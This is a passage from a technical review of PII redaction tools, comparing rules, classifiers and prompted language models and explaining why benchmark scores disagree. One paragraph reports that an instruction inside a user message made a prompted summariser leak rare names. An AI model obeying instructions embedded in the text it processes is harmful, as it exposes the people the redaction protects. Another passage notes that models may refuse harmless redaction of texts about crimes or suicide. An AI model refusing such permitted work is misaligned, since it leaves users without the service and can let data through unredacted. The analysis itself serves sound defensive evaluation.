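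Privacy Filter does not accept a policy at run time. The software around it can ignore a whole category, so a company that wants to keep all dates needs no new training. Adding a category for medical conditions, or separating contractors' numbers from employees', requires fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples labelled under the new policy.

Fine-tuning can work with a modest number of examples. OpenAI tested this on SPY, a collection of invented medical consultations and legal questions that counts only the question writer's details as personal data. Before fine-tuning, Privacy Filter also marked other people's details, and its F1 was 0.545. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data raised F1 to 0.879, and using 10% raised it to 0.962. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, so a company with more varied documents will probably need more examples.

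Policies written in plain language can cover much more than personal data. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) pairs 514 essays and emails with 187 security policies. One policy protects only the names of course instructors. Another covers all strategic business, financial, operational, legal and diplomatic information, which can't be reduced to a list of entity types.

Even with a written policy, a language model may leave sensitive facts that a reader can infer. Jeon and colleagues listed the small facts a reader could infer from each text, then used a language model to judge which ones a reader could still infer after redaction. Eleven models that could only mask words and phrases removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts. Masking often fails because the remaining words can still imply the fact. For example, an email that mentions a meeting at a company may suggest that the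 writer works there. Rewriting the text usually removed more of the sensitive facts, but also more of the harmless ones.

Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, trained a small model, Phi-3.5, to redact text according to whatever rule the user writes. They used a larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to create the training data, which consisted of fictional business documents, redaction rules for them, correct redactions and a reason for each. They included many passages with nothing sensitive in them so that Phi-3.5 would learn when to leave text unchanged.

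The researchers' program splits a document into chunks and sends each one to Phi-3.5 with the user's rule. The model labels the chunk as sensitive or not, lists the sensitive spans with an explanation for each, and returns a redacted chunk. The program then joins the chunks, keeping the original text of any chunk in which the model found nothing sensitive. The model redacted over 95% of the sensitive content in tests, but the researchers had assembled and labelled the test documents themselves, so the figure may not hold for other people's documents and rules.

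Chunking can separate a clue from the detail it explains. If "I am the only night trainer" ended one chunk and "I have epilepsy" began the next, the model would never process them together. Phi-3.5's explanations may help a reviewer, but they are generated text and, unlike Presidio's decision trace, do not record how the model reached its decision.

### Failures that come from generating text

A language model that generates its answer can fail in ways that a classifier cannot. The table compares the designs. For prompted detection, it assumes that the program checks the model's list against the original text and makes the edits to that text itself.

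| Failure | Prompted detection | Prompted substitution | Privacy Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented span | The program can catch it | Possible | Cannot happen |
| Malformed output | The program can catch it | Possible | Cannot happen |
| Altered or dropped sentence | Cannot happen | Possible | Cannot happen |
| Refusal | Possible | Possible | Cannot happen |
| Different results on different runs | Possible | Possible | Unlikely with the same version and settings |
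| Value copied from the prompt's examples | The program can catch it | Possible | Cannot happen |

**Invented spans.** A model that returns the whole text with placeholders can add one where the original had no personal data. One model tested in *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) turned "Thank you for your interest." into "Thank you for your interest, `<NAME>`!", which suggests that the original contained a name. In prompted detection, a program can search the original for each string the model returns and reject any it doesn't find. Privacy Filter labels only words that are in the text, though it can mislabel them.

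Garza and colleagues found that models without extra training or worked examples often failed to return a masked sentence. GPT-4's output scored 0.54 for word overlap with the correct redaction, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.93 when the prompt included similar worked examples. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Prompts can also contain mistakes. The example answer in *CAPID*'s prompt gives "John Smith" the type "family", which is not one of the 15 types the prompt allows. A program that accepted only those types would reject output that followed the example. Settings that force valid JSON output prevent broken syntax, but not a missing name or a misspelled string.

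**Altered or dropped sentences.** A model that writes out the whole text can shorten, correct or omit parts of it. If it uses placeholders, a program can check that everything outside them matches the original. This check is much weaker with surrogates. The instruction used by Albanese and colleagues lets the model change any noun or number, so a program cannot distinguish a surrogate from a mistake. It could still count the sentences and compare the other words.

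**Refusals.** Developers train general models to decline some requests, and a text about a crime, a suicide attempt or a stolen password could trigger a refusal even though redacting it is harmless. If the program reads the refusal as an empty list, it will pass the text on unredacted, as if it contained no personal data. A safe program stops if the reply is not a valid list.

**Variation between runs.** A generative model normally picks each word piece partly at random, so it can redact the same message differently from one run to the next. Albanese and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero and fixed the random seed. These settings help on an organisation's own machines, but a cloud provider can change the model or how it runs. Even at zero temperature, a small change in the message can change how the model handles a name elsewhere in it.

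### Surrogates copied from the prompt

*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) combines several of these designs. Privacy Filter finds the personal data, and a very small language model, Bonsai-1.7B, generates replacements for names, addresses and dates. The Faker library generates random fake phone numbers, emails and account numbers. Ordinary code then inserts the replacements, using the same one each time a value recurs.

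The prompt for Bonsai contained three worked examples, each with a real value and a fake one. In a pilot run, the model often ignored its input and returned one of the examples. It replaced a Chinese name, a Japanese name and a German name with "Alice Johnson", the fake name in the first example. It replaced a Chinese address with "123 Main Street, Boston MA 02101".

Sadani and Kumar suspected that compression had caused the failures, because Bonsai stores its parameters in about one bit each, far fewer than usual. They repeated five of the failed cases with a version that uses 1.58 bits per parameter. The outputs were identical, so they concluded that the prompt was responsible. Their test shows that the 1-bit format was not the specific cause, but both versions of this small model are heavily compressed, so a test with an uncompressed version would have been stronger evidence.

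To solve this, they prepared a separate set of examples for each language and date format. For each value, a program chooses three examples from the matching set, always the same three for the same value. "Müller-Schulz" then became "Anna Becker", and all 482 requests passed the program's checks. But those checks reject only empty answers, answers containing only punctuation and answers identical to the input, so a name copied from the examples passes.

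The model was still copying names from the prompt within each language. Across 160 English documents with 274 mentions of people, it used only 10 different surrogate names, while Faker used 31. The five most common were all "real" names from the prompt's examples. If a company built its examples from actual customer records, this failure could put one customer's name into another customer's document.

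Albanese and colleagues also include fixed examples in their prompt, though their models are much larger and may copy them less. Larger models also tend to repeat their own inventions. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues used language models to fill documents with invented details, the same names recurred, including Priya, Dmitri and Okafor. The models also produced number sequences such as 123456, and phone numbers with the exchange 555, which American fiction uses for fake numbers. Several of these problems remained when the researchers forced structured output, and they had to combine the models with Faker and other controls.

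Such patterns weaken the "hidden in plain sight" protection that surrogates offer, because if ten familiar names appear throughout a collection, an unfamiliar name is more likely to be real.

### Why it matters where the model runs

A model has to receive the unredacted message in order to redact it. If the company sends Ines's message to a cloud model for redaction, the provider gets her name, her phone number and the sentence about epilepsy. If the same provider's model then writes the work order, the redaction hasn't hidden anything from that provider.

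Garza and colleagues argue for running open models on an organisation's own machines because closed services require trust in a third party. They note that hospitals and banks may face legal limits on sending personal data to outside services. They wrongly count Presidio, which can run locally, among the closed services.

Cloud redaction can still be reasonable when the aim is to protect the text from later readers. For example, a hospital whose contract already allows a provider to process its records could use that provider's model to prepare a dataset for outside researchers. The provider would see only data it was already allowed to handle.

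Running the model locally limits which ones an organisation can use. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in the tests by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, but it is available only as a cloud service. They also used a hosting company to run two large open models, with 397 and 754 billion parameters, which few organisations could run themselves. Albanese and colleagues acknowledge that even their models of 7 and 20 billion parameters need far more computing power than rules do. Privacy Filter needs much less than these models, and Sadani and Kumar ran their whole system on an ordinary processor with 31 GB of memory and no graphics card.

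Even when the model runs locally, the intermediate data is as sensitive as Presidio's decision traces. In prompted detection, the model's reply lists all the sensitive data in the message, and Privacy Filter's JSON output includes the full original text and every detected value.

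## Detection accuracy and why published scores disagree

Published figures for Presidio's recall run from 0.13 to 1.00. The lowest comes from *PIIBench*, which merges ten public datasets. *The effectiveness of personal data detection in LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Paracuellos, Such and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest, on prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT. Albanese and colleagues measured 0.56 on customer-service chats. The toolkit was essentially the same each time, but the texts, the types of data that counted and the rules for a match all differed. In the highest-scoring test, the researchers had also used Presidio to help produce the labels they treated as correct.

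### A recall of 1.00 on chat prompts

Paracuellos and colleagues tested Presidio, with its default settings, and three small language models from 2024 on the same 4,047 prompts from 156 conversations. The models were nuExtract 1.5 (3.8 billion parameters), which specialises in extracting data from text, and the general models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 (3 billion each). The scores below are micro-averages, which pool the counts for all types of data before calculating precision and recall.

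| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| nuExtract 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The paper also reports precision, recall and F1 for each type of data, but the F1 values don't match the precision and recall. Presidio's precision of 0.47 and recall of 1.00 on email addresses should give an F1 of 0.64, but the paper reports 0.28. The pooled figures are consistent with each other.

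The perfect recall comes from how the labels were made. Paracuellos and colleagues took them from *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of what people disclose to ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues ran Presidio over 50,496 shared conversations, kept the roughly 30,000 in which it found something, and sampled 200 of those. Their coders read each sampled conversation with Presidio's findings highlighted, and recorded whether each type of data it had detected was really there.

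Testing Presidio against that record is close to comparing it with its own output. If Presidio missed the only phone number in a conversation, the coders had no highlighted phone number to confirm, so the number was probably missing from the answer key too. Had Ines Halvorsen's maintenance message been in the sample, the coders would have confirmed her name and phone number, nobody would have asked about "the only night trainer with epilepsy", and Presidio would have scored 1.00 on that message. Its only miss in the test was a passport number, which the newer version labelled as a US driving licence.

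There are also only 117 labels, and each records only that a type of data occurs somewhere in a conversation. A tool that finds one name out of ten therefore scores as well as one that finds all ten.

Presidio's precision of 0.16 is more informative, though it also depends on the policy for what counts as personal data. The coders did not count names of public figures such as Taylor Swift or made-up numbers such as 123-456-7890, which Presidio cannot distinguish from private data. They judged that 94 of the 200 conversations Presidio had flagged contained no personal data.

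The three language models were at a disadvantage because anything they found that Presidio had missed would usually count as a false positive. The prompt fields that the paper quotes include date of birth and age, but the answer key includes dates and times of any kind. Dates were the most common type in the key, with 32 of the 117 labels, and the models found between 0% and 16% of them. The test is therefore only weak evidence about small language models, and it provides no evidence about large ones.

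### Benchmarks on which Presidio misses most of the data

*PIIBench* tested a default installation of Presidio on 1,398 records containing 3,383 labelled items. Presidio's precision was 0.15 and its recall 0.13, giving an F1 of 0.14, the best of the eight systems tested. However, 873 of the labelled items are accounting tags from company filings, such as revenue and earnings per share, which don't identify anyone. Presidio found about 430 items, so leaving out the accounting tags would raise its recall only to 0.17.

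Other details suggest faults in the test. The category for people includes ages, heights and eye colours, so a tool that finds every name still misses much of it. Presidio's F1 on email addresses is only 0.13, although they have an almost fixed form that a pattern should catch. *PIIBench* converts all ten datasets to word-by-word labels and then maps Presidio's character positions onto them, and a mistake in that conversion seems a more likely cause than a failure of the pattern. *PIIBench* also attributes a score of zero on IP addresses to Presidio not covering them, but Zhang and colleagues had used Presidio to find IP addresses three years earlier. Recall is probably higher than 0.13 on any text that an organisation would redact in practice.

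The most recent low score comes from a vendor, the Lisbon startup Opami, which published a benchmark alongside its own privacy model on 2 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Opami founder says 'your business is none of AI's business'*). The benchmark, OpamiBench Multi, covers 39 languages. Its 1,558 documents contain 36,595 labelled details.

| Tool | Share of private details missed |
| --- | --- |
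| Opami Protect | 8.3% |
| GLiNER2-PII (Fastino) | 31.9% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 59.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 63.9% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 68.6% |

Opami's founder, Greg Stoos, built the model and the benchmark and ran every test himself. Nobody outside Opami had run the benchmark before the launch, but Stoos has since published the data, the scoring program and the raw output of each run, so others can check the figures. The model also came first on four benchmarks built by other people, hiding 94.9% to 98.2% of the private details. Stoos ran those tests too, and describes them as a cross-check rather than independent evidence.

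A company that writes the labelling policy and also builds the model will usually end up with a model that fits the policy, even if it doesn't intend to favour its own product. The choice of languages probably affected the scores as well. Stoos ran each rival with its default settings, and Presidio's default language model is for English. Fastino's model, trained on seven languages, missed less than half as much as Presidio. The gap between Opami's model and the rest may be real, but someone with no stake in the result needs to confirm its size.

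### Which detector leads on which text

The broadest comparison so far is by Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, who tested Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and ran up to four other detectors on many of them:

- **Presidio**, version 2.2, with its default settings.
- **GLiNER**, a small open model that looks for whatever types of data the user names.
- **XLM-RoBERTa**, a multilingual model that other researchers had trained to label people, places and organisations.
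- **GPT-4o**, a general OpenAI model from 2024, which Uppala prompted to return a list of all the personal data in each text.

None of them had any extra training for the test. The table gives the F1 scores on English text.

| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | XLM-RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented general text (AI4Privacy) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.269 | 0.543 |
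| Invented general text (Nemotron) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.127 | 0.478 |
| Customer support (Kiji) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | not tested | 0.420 |
| Financial documents (Gretel) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.152 | 0.576 |
| Medical consultations (SPY) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.111 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions (SPY) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.156 | 0.587 |
| News (CoNLL-2003) | 0.569 | 0.391 | 0.428 | 0.479 | not tested |
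| General named entities (MultiCoNER) | 0.397 | 0.497 | 0.754 | 0.546 | not tested |

Privacy Filter leads on invented general text and customer support, while GPT-4o leads clearly on medical and legal text and narrowly on financial documents. On the medical questions, GPT-4o found 95% of the labelled personal data and Privacy Filter found 82%. Uppala treats GPT-4o as the upper limit for large models, but much stronger models were available by late 2026, so large models' lead on medical and legal text may now be larger.

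Presidio scores lower than Privacy Filter on every dataset except MultiCoNER, which tests general entity recognition. The gap is wider in some other languages. On customer-support text in French, German and Spanish, Presidio scored between 0.37 and 0.41 with spaCy models for those languages, while Privacy Filter scored between 0.60 and 0.65.

The columns are not fully comparable, because Uppala accepted any overlap with the labelled span for XLM-RoBERTa but required exact boundaries for the others. This affects one of the paper's main practical findings, that XLM-RoBERTa overtakes Privacy Filter once it is fine-tuned on about 500 labelled examples of general text, about 1,000 of medical text or about 100 of customer-support text in French, German or Spanish. On medical text, XLM-RoBERTa leads at that point by 0.473 to 0.464, and using the same matching rule for both models could easily reverse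 the order. Uppala also didn't fine-tune Privacy Filter, though an organisation with 500 labelled examples could.

### Token scores, span scores and types

OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter show how much a score depends on the matching rule. On CredData, a collection of program code containing passwords and access keys, the same output had an F1 of 0.842 when OpenAI counted word pieces and 0.617 when it counted exact spans. A tool that marks 38 characters of a 40-character access key gets nearly full credit for word pieces and none for exact spans. The word-piece score better reflects the risk for a key, since two leftover characters are of little use to a thief, but it can understate the risk for a full name, because the missed piece could be the surname.

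OpenAI reported scores of 0.960 when counted by word pieces and 0.926 when counted by spans on PII-Masking-300k, an AI4Privacy collection. Uppala's score of 0.855 appears to come from a sample of the same collection.

Many benchmarks also require the tool to identify the type of personal data correctly. Garza and colleagues scored each model's output twice, first on whether it had masked the right text and then also on whether the label was right. Under the stricter rule, recall fell from 0.834 to 0.553 for their instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, an open model, but only from 0.981 to 0.960 for their best model, an instruction-tuned DeepSeek.

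A wrong type is often harmless in redaction, because the text is removed either way. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found that when rival detectors missed an identifier that their own detector found, the rivals had usually labelled it as another type. One model labelled a German payment card number as a tax number, and another as a phone number. If a placeholder replaced the number, the reader would see the wrong tag but not the number itself. The type matters when different types are treated differently, for example when a company blocks messages that contain tax numbers but allows phone numbers.

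A lenient rule doesn't always rescue a tool. Presidio's F1 on the multilingual benchmark *REDACT* (2026) was 0.195 even with credit for partial overlaps.

### Label sets that do not correspond

SPY, the collection of invented medical and legal questions, illustrates the effect of a model and a benchmark defining personal data differently. Three teams tested Privacy Filter on it without fine-tuning. One of them, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), works at Fastino and compared Privacy Filter with its own model in *GLiNER2-PII*.

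| Test | Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Word pieces | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| Uppala, medical | Exact span | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 |
| Uppala, legal | Exact span | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, medical | Exact span and type | 0.271 | 0.671 | 0.386 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, legal | Exact span and type | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0.360 |

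The scores fall as the scoring rule gets stricter, though the teams also used different samples. Matching types is a particular problem because SPY labels names and usernames separately, while Privacy Filter puts both in one category. A fixed mapping has to assign that category to one label or the other, so some correct findings presumably counted as errors.

Precision is low in every row because SPY labels only the question writer's details. OpenAI's fine-tuning on 10% of the training data raised F1 to 0.962, mainly by raising precision from 0.414 to 0.963. Recall rose from 0.795 to 0.960, partly because the model learned SPY's unusual account numbers. The untuned model was therefore following a different policy from SPY's, one that is better for some users. For example, the policy for Ines's message removes her colleague Jack's name as well as her own, but a model tuned on SPY would learn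 to leave Jack's name in.

Fine-tuning on SPY did not always help. Uppala's XLM-RoBERTa scored only 0.477 on the medical questions after training on all 3,592 available examples. Training length may explain part of the difference, since Uppala trained for three passes through the data, while OpenAI's best result with 10% of the data came on pass 39.

Dates cause a similar mismatch for Presidio. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared a new tool with Presidio on 1,124 queries and reported that Presidio had a precision of 50.78% on dates of birth. Presidio has no type for dates of birth, only a general one for dates and times, so each correctly detected appointment or deadline counted as a false alarm. This would be a nuisance for an organisation that wanted to keep other dates, but not for one that wanted to remove all dates, as American health privacy rules largely require.

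Mismatched definitions may also explain part of the disagreement over non-Latin scripts. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.03 for Privacy Filter on Ukrainian and 0.04 on Farsi, while OpenAI reported 0.90 on Russian and 0.88 on Arabic. Uppala used MultiCoNER, whose names come from encyclopaedic and news text and therefore often belong to public figures, while Privacy Filter's definition covers only private people. That would lower the score in every language, including English, which reached only 0.397. It can't explain why Ukrainian scored so much lower than English, so the model probably also recognises fewer names in non-Latin scripts. OpenAI tested on sentences its own models wrote, which are probably easier than real text.

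### Default settings

*PIIBench*, Paracuellos and colleagues, Uppala and Stoos all ran Presidio with its default settings. Their results show what an organisation gets if it installs the toolkit and changes nothing, as many do, but not how well the toolkit can perform when someone configures it properly.

Presidio, for example, can detect organisation names but doesn't report them by default. It found none of the 294 organisation and company names in *PIIBench*. When Stoos switched organisation names on, the share of details that Presidio hid rose from 31.4% to 36.4%. That put it level with Privacy Filter, which hid 36.1%, and about four points behind Google's tool. Fastino's model still hid nearly twice as much, so this setting explains only part of Presidio's low score.

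Paracuellos and colleagues used the default score threshold of zero, so they counted every weak pattern match as a finding. A threshold of 0.35 or 0.4 might have given noticeably better precision. Privacy Filter's decoder settings have a similar effect, and every untuned score above for it reflects one choice of those settings.

### Templated synthetic text

Real personal data is hard to share, so most benchmarks use invented text. Programs often generate this text by inserting random values into templates, which can produce unnatural sentences. One AI4Privacy sentence reads "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", and the answer key labels the code as a passport number. The generator has apparently put the number where a person would write "passport", so a detector can identify it only by its format.

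The words around a value strongly affect whether a detector finds it. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms. Recall was 0.863 when a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the value, 0.705 when the clue came after it, and 0.584 when there was no clue. The way a benchmark words its examples can therefore change a tool's recall by about 28 percentage points.

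A model trained on one set of templates may learn the templates rather than how to recognize personal data in other text. Garza and colleagues fine-tuned several models on English AI4Privacy text and tested them on 1,000 held-out examples from the same source. They then tested some of the models on Spanish and Italian text, and on English text from a different dataset. The table gives recall, which here counts a masked item as found even if the model gave it the wrong type.

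| Model | Same source | Spanish | Italian | Different English dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT classifier, trained on the source | 0.982 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.962 | 0.878 | 0.966 | 0.700 |
| DeepSeek, fine-tuned | 0.978 | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4, shown similar examples | 0.900 | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.776 |

The fine-tuned models kept most of their recall in languages they had not trained on, but lost 25 to 30 points on unfamiliar English text. The Spanish and Italian sets contained translations of the English examples or text built from English templates, so their sentence structure was largely the same. GPT-4, which had no extra training and was only given similar examples in its prompt, lost the least. The BERT classifier, a much smaller and older type of model, matched the fine-tuned language models on familiar text but masked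 far too much in Spanish and Italian, where its precision was 0.41 and 0.30.

A model's score of 0.98 on text from its own training source is a poor predictor of its recall on an organisation's documents. Zaratiana and colleagues left PII-Masking-300k out of their tests because several of the public models had trained on other parts of it.

A test built from a few templates also has less variety than one with the same number of independently written examples. Sadani and Kumar ran Privacy Filter on the 100 synthetic examples that come with it and measured an F1 of 0.587, far below the 0.926 that OpenAI reported on PII-Masking-300k. All 100 examples came from seven templates, so one template that the model handles badly would affect about 14 of them.

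### Errors in the answer key

OpenAI's staff found that many of Privacy Filter's apparent mistakes on PII-Masking-300k were errors in the dataset's labels. They first used rules to clean up obvious errors, such as placeholder values labelled as personal data. They then used GPT-5.4 to check the spans that Privacy Filter had marked as personal data but the dataset had not. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of these spans, across some 8,000 examples, as personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with all of them. No longer counting the 10,000 spans as errors raised the word-piece F1 from 0.960 to 0.974 and the precision from 0.940 to 0.968.

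The correction is reasonable, but it can only help the model that OpenAI was testing. The reviewers looked at spans that Privacy Filter had marked. If both the dataset and Privacy Filter had missed a name, nobody looked at it, and it still doesn't count as a leak. OpenAI also tried the reverse check, on labelled data that Privacy Filter had missed, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the human reviewers on only 85% of those cases, so OpenAI made no changes. A rival tool scored against the corrected labels would not benefit in the same way, because any personal data it found that the labels still missed would count as a false alarm.

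Hsu and Berlin at Cisco relabelled all of two benchmarks, AI4Privacy's 500k collection and Nemotron, without using any detector's output. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini apply the definitions. A value counted only if its form or the surrounding text made its type clear.

In five AI4Privacy categories, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were labelled only in the original answer key. A word naming the type of personal data, such as "passport" or its translation, appeared in 54.2% of the examples labelled in both keys but in 0.24% of those labelled only in the original.

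Relabeling the test data changed the scores a lot, even though the detectors' output was the same. The recall of Cisco's own model on Social Security numbers rose from 0.237 under the original labels to 0.923 under the new ones. The new Nemotron labels added IP addresses that appear inside web addresses, and the recall of Nvidia's GLiNER model on IP addresses fell from 0.995 to 0.721. Nvidia had trained that model on Nemotron, so it had probably learned to skip these addresses because the original labels left them out.

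The new labels contain some errors. Hsu and Berlin had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, judge a sample of the AI4Privacy disagreements, and the models chose the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases, respectively. Some of the rejected labels were valid, such as a number in the format of a Swiss social security number. Cisco also trained its detector on labels made with the same definitions, which gives the detector an advantage when it is scored against the new labels. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones, so most of its lead doesn't depend on the relabelling.

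### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test starts from one written policy, with every tool's data types mapped to it. Hsu and Berlin compared only the types that clearly corresponded, which left seven categories in each benchmark. That avoids penalising a tool for types it doesn't look for, but it also hides gaps in coverage, so a buyer needs a separate list of what each tool can't detect. Annotators should either write the answer key without seeing any tool's output or review the combined findings of all the tools. Reviewing only one tool's findings favours that tool, as happened with the ChatGPT conversations and, to a smaller extent, with PII-Masking-300k.

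Tools should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because any detector can reach high recall by marking nearly everything. Hsu and Berlin ran each detector on 100,000 real chat conversations, set its threshold so that it wrongly reported a given type in at most 0.1% of them, and compared recall at that threshold. Matching the rate is harder for Presidio, whose pattern scores take only a few values, so changing the threshold moves its false-alarm rate in jumps.

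For redaction, it makes sense to score the same output twice. One score would ignore identifier types and count any identifier that a reader can still make out as a leak. The other would require the correct type and boundaries, which matter to organisations that treat types differently or want to restore the original values.

The test text should come from a source that none of the tools trained on, and it should contain enough labelled items to tell the tools apart. If a tool finds 90% of 300 labelled items, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, and wider if the items share a few templates or documents. A sample of that size is enough to separate Privacy Filter from Presidio on most of Uppala's benchmarks, but not to choose between two tools that differ by two points. The margin also has to be calculated separately for each type of data. The ChatGPT study had only one passport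 number, which is too few to estimate accuracy for that type.

An organisation choosing a tool can test the candidates on a few hundred of its own documents. Before running any of the tools, two people label the personal data under the organisation's own policy and settle their disagreements. The organisation then tunes each tool on some of the documents and compares them on the rest.

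## Personal data that each method misses

Two tools with the same recall can miss very different personal data. Most misses have one of six causes, and each method is more prone to some than to others.

| Cause | Example | Methods that suffer most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A name that no list or model knows | Albanir, a rare Brazilian first name | Patterns, name-finding models, Privacy Filter |
| A foreign number format | An identity number from a country that nobody configured | Patterns |
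| An identifier without a fixed shape | A username or an order number | Patterns; Privacy Filter, outside its eight categories |
| A partly given or disguised identifier | "J. Smith", or the last four digits of a card | Patterns; Privacy Filter, for some disguises |
| Another language or script | A Ukrainian name in Cyrillic letters | Presidio's default English model, Privacy Filter |
| A meaning set far away in the text | A number that only an earlier paragraph identifies as an account number | Patterns, Privacy Filter |

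In several comparisons, large prompted models missed less personal data than the other methods, but they have their own failures. Clues such as "the only night trainer" identify someone even when no identifier remains. They are a separate problem, and the text has to be rewritten to remove them.

### Names that no list or model knows

A regular expression can match the format of a phone number, but names have no fixed format. When Yashwant and colleagues ran patterns alone on 100 CVs, the patterns found all the applicants' details, presumably because a CV puts those in predictable places. The patterns also found the referees' phone numbers but missed all 100 referees' names. The three designs that included a name-finding model caught everything. A referee's name, job title and employer are often enough to find the person, who may not know that the CV exists.

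Real text is harder for the models too. In the tutoring sessions that Zhou and colleagues studied, a redaction system that used Presidio had missed 159 names. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested several tools on 1,067 American police narratives of at least 250 words. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a report without names or mentions of race, and the researchers had built bc2, which prompts GPT-4.1, to produce such reports.

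| Tool | Narratives with at least one name left |
| --- | --- |
| None (original text) | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL (an OpenAI toolkit) with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 | 2.1% |

This measure is strict, because one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. If a tool finds 95% of names and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one in a report with 20 names is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Privacy Filter may also have left in some officers' names because it looks only for private people. The figure for bc2 is probably optimistic, since the researchers revised its prompts after studying its errors on the same narratives. Before the revision, bc2 left a name in 11.1% of the narratives, still half the rate of the next best tool.

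Large language models have trouble recognising rare names that resemble other words. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into five two-sentence texts that would make sense with either meaning, and asked 12 models to find the personal data.

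All but one of the models found at least 96% of 200 common American first names, but only 59% to 87% of the rare ones. Names that resemble minerals were the hardest, and GPT-5 found 12% of those. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognised only 66% of a sample of names that models often got wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which were tested later, found 92% to 93% of the rare names, so these newer models have closed much of the gap.

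A prompted model can also miss a name because the text contains something that looks like an instruction. Pham and colleagues tested the summarising step of Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. In this step, Claude is prompted to leave names out of its summaries. When the user's message asked for a certain word to stay unchanged, the share of summaries containing the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2% for rare names but didn't change for common ones. Clio has later steps that can catch such leaks, but a simpler redaction pipeline may not. Patterns and token classifiers don't follow instructions, so they can't fail in this way.

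### Foreign number formats

Rule-based tools find only the formats they have patterns for, and some patterns have to be switched on, such as those for several countries' identity numbers in Presidio. Even common types of data can appear in too many formats for the patterns to cover. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that Presidio missed a fifth of phone numbers in tidy English sentences and slightly more in messy ones, where it failed on numbers with extensions.

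Writing patterns for each country helps. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 combinations of language and country, including Polish in Poland and Hindi in India. They used patterns to find items such as India's Aadhaar number, and GPT-4o to find names, addresses, usernames and passwords. Many countries' numbers look alike, so they also used GPT-4o to choose the type when several patterns matched.

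The combination had a recall of 0.605, compared with 0.437 for GPT-4o alone and 0.362 for models trained to label names. The name-labeling models could not have done well, because they detect about four types of data and the test covered more than 300. The combination missed about 40% of the items, but the test counted partly masked items as misses because it required exact boundaries.

Addresses also differ between countries. On the 100 synthetic examples that come with Privacy Filter, Sadani and Kumar found that non-English addresses were the largest source of the model's misses.

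### Identifiers without a fixed shape

A username can be almost any string. Pham and colleagues tested three models on more than 4,000 real Reddit usernames that look like ordinary hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog". GPT-5-mini found 37% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20% and gpt-oss-20B 19%. The same models found between 62% and 87% of the usernames of 200 very active accounts.

An order number usually has a fixed format within one company, but the format differs between companies. A company can write a Presidio recogniser for its own format, but a general tool has to identify the number from the surrounding words. The tool also has to treat that type of number as sensitive, and Privacy Filter is limited here because its categories are fixed.

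In *ASIRF*, Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) compared Privacy Filter with small open language models that were given written definitions of the types of sensitive data for each kind of text. The table gives the recall of Privacy Filter and Ministral 14B, the best of these models.

| Text | Privacy Filter | Ministral 14B with definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 0.270 | 0.801 |
| Healthcare | 0.206 | 0.761 |
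| Cybersecurity | 0.530 | 0.936 |
| Invented archive | 0.217 | 0.908 |
| Invented immigration office | 0.348 | 0.911 |
| General personal data (PII-Masking-300k) | 0.800 | 0.821 |
| Medical and legal questions (SPY) | 0.863 | 0.922 |
| Passwords and keys in code (CredData) | 0.861 | 0.972 |

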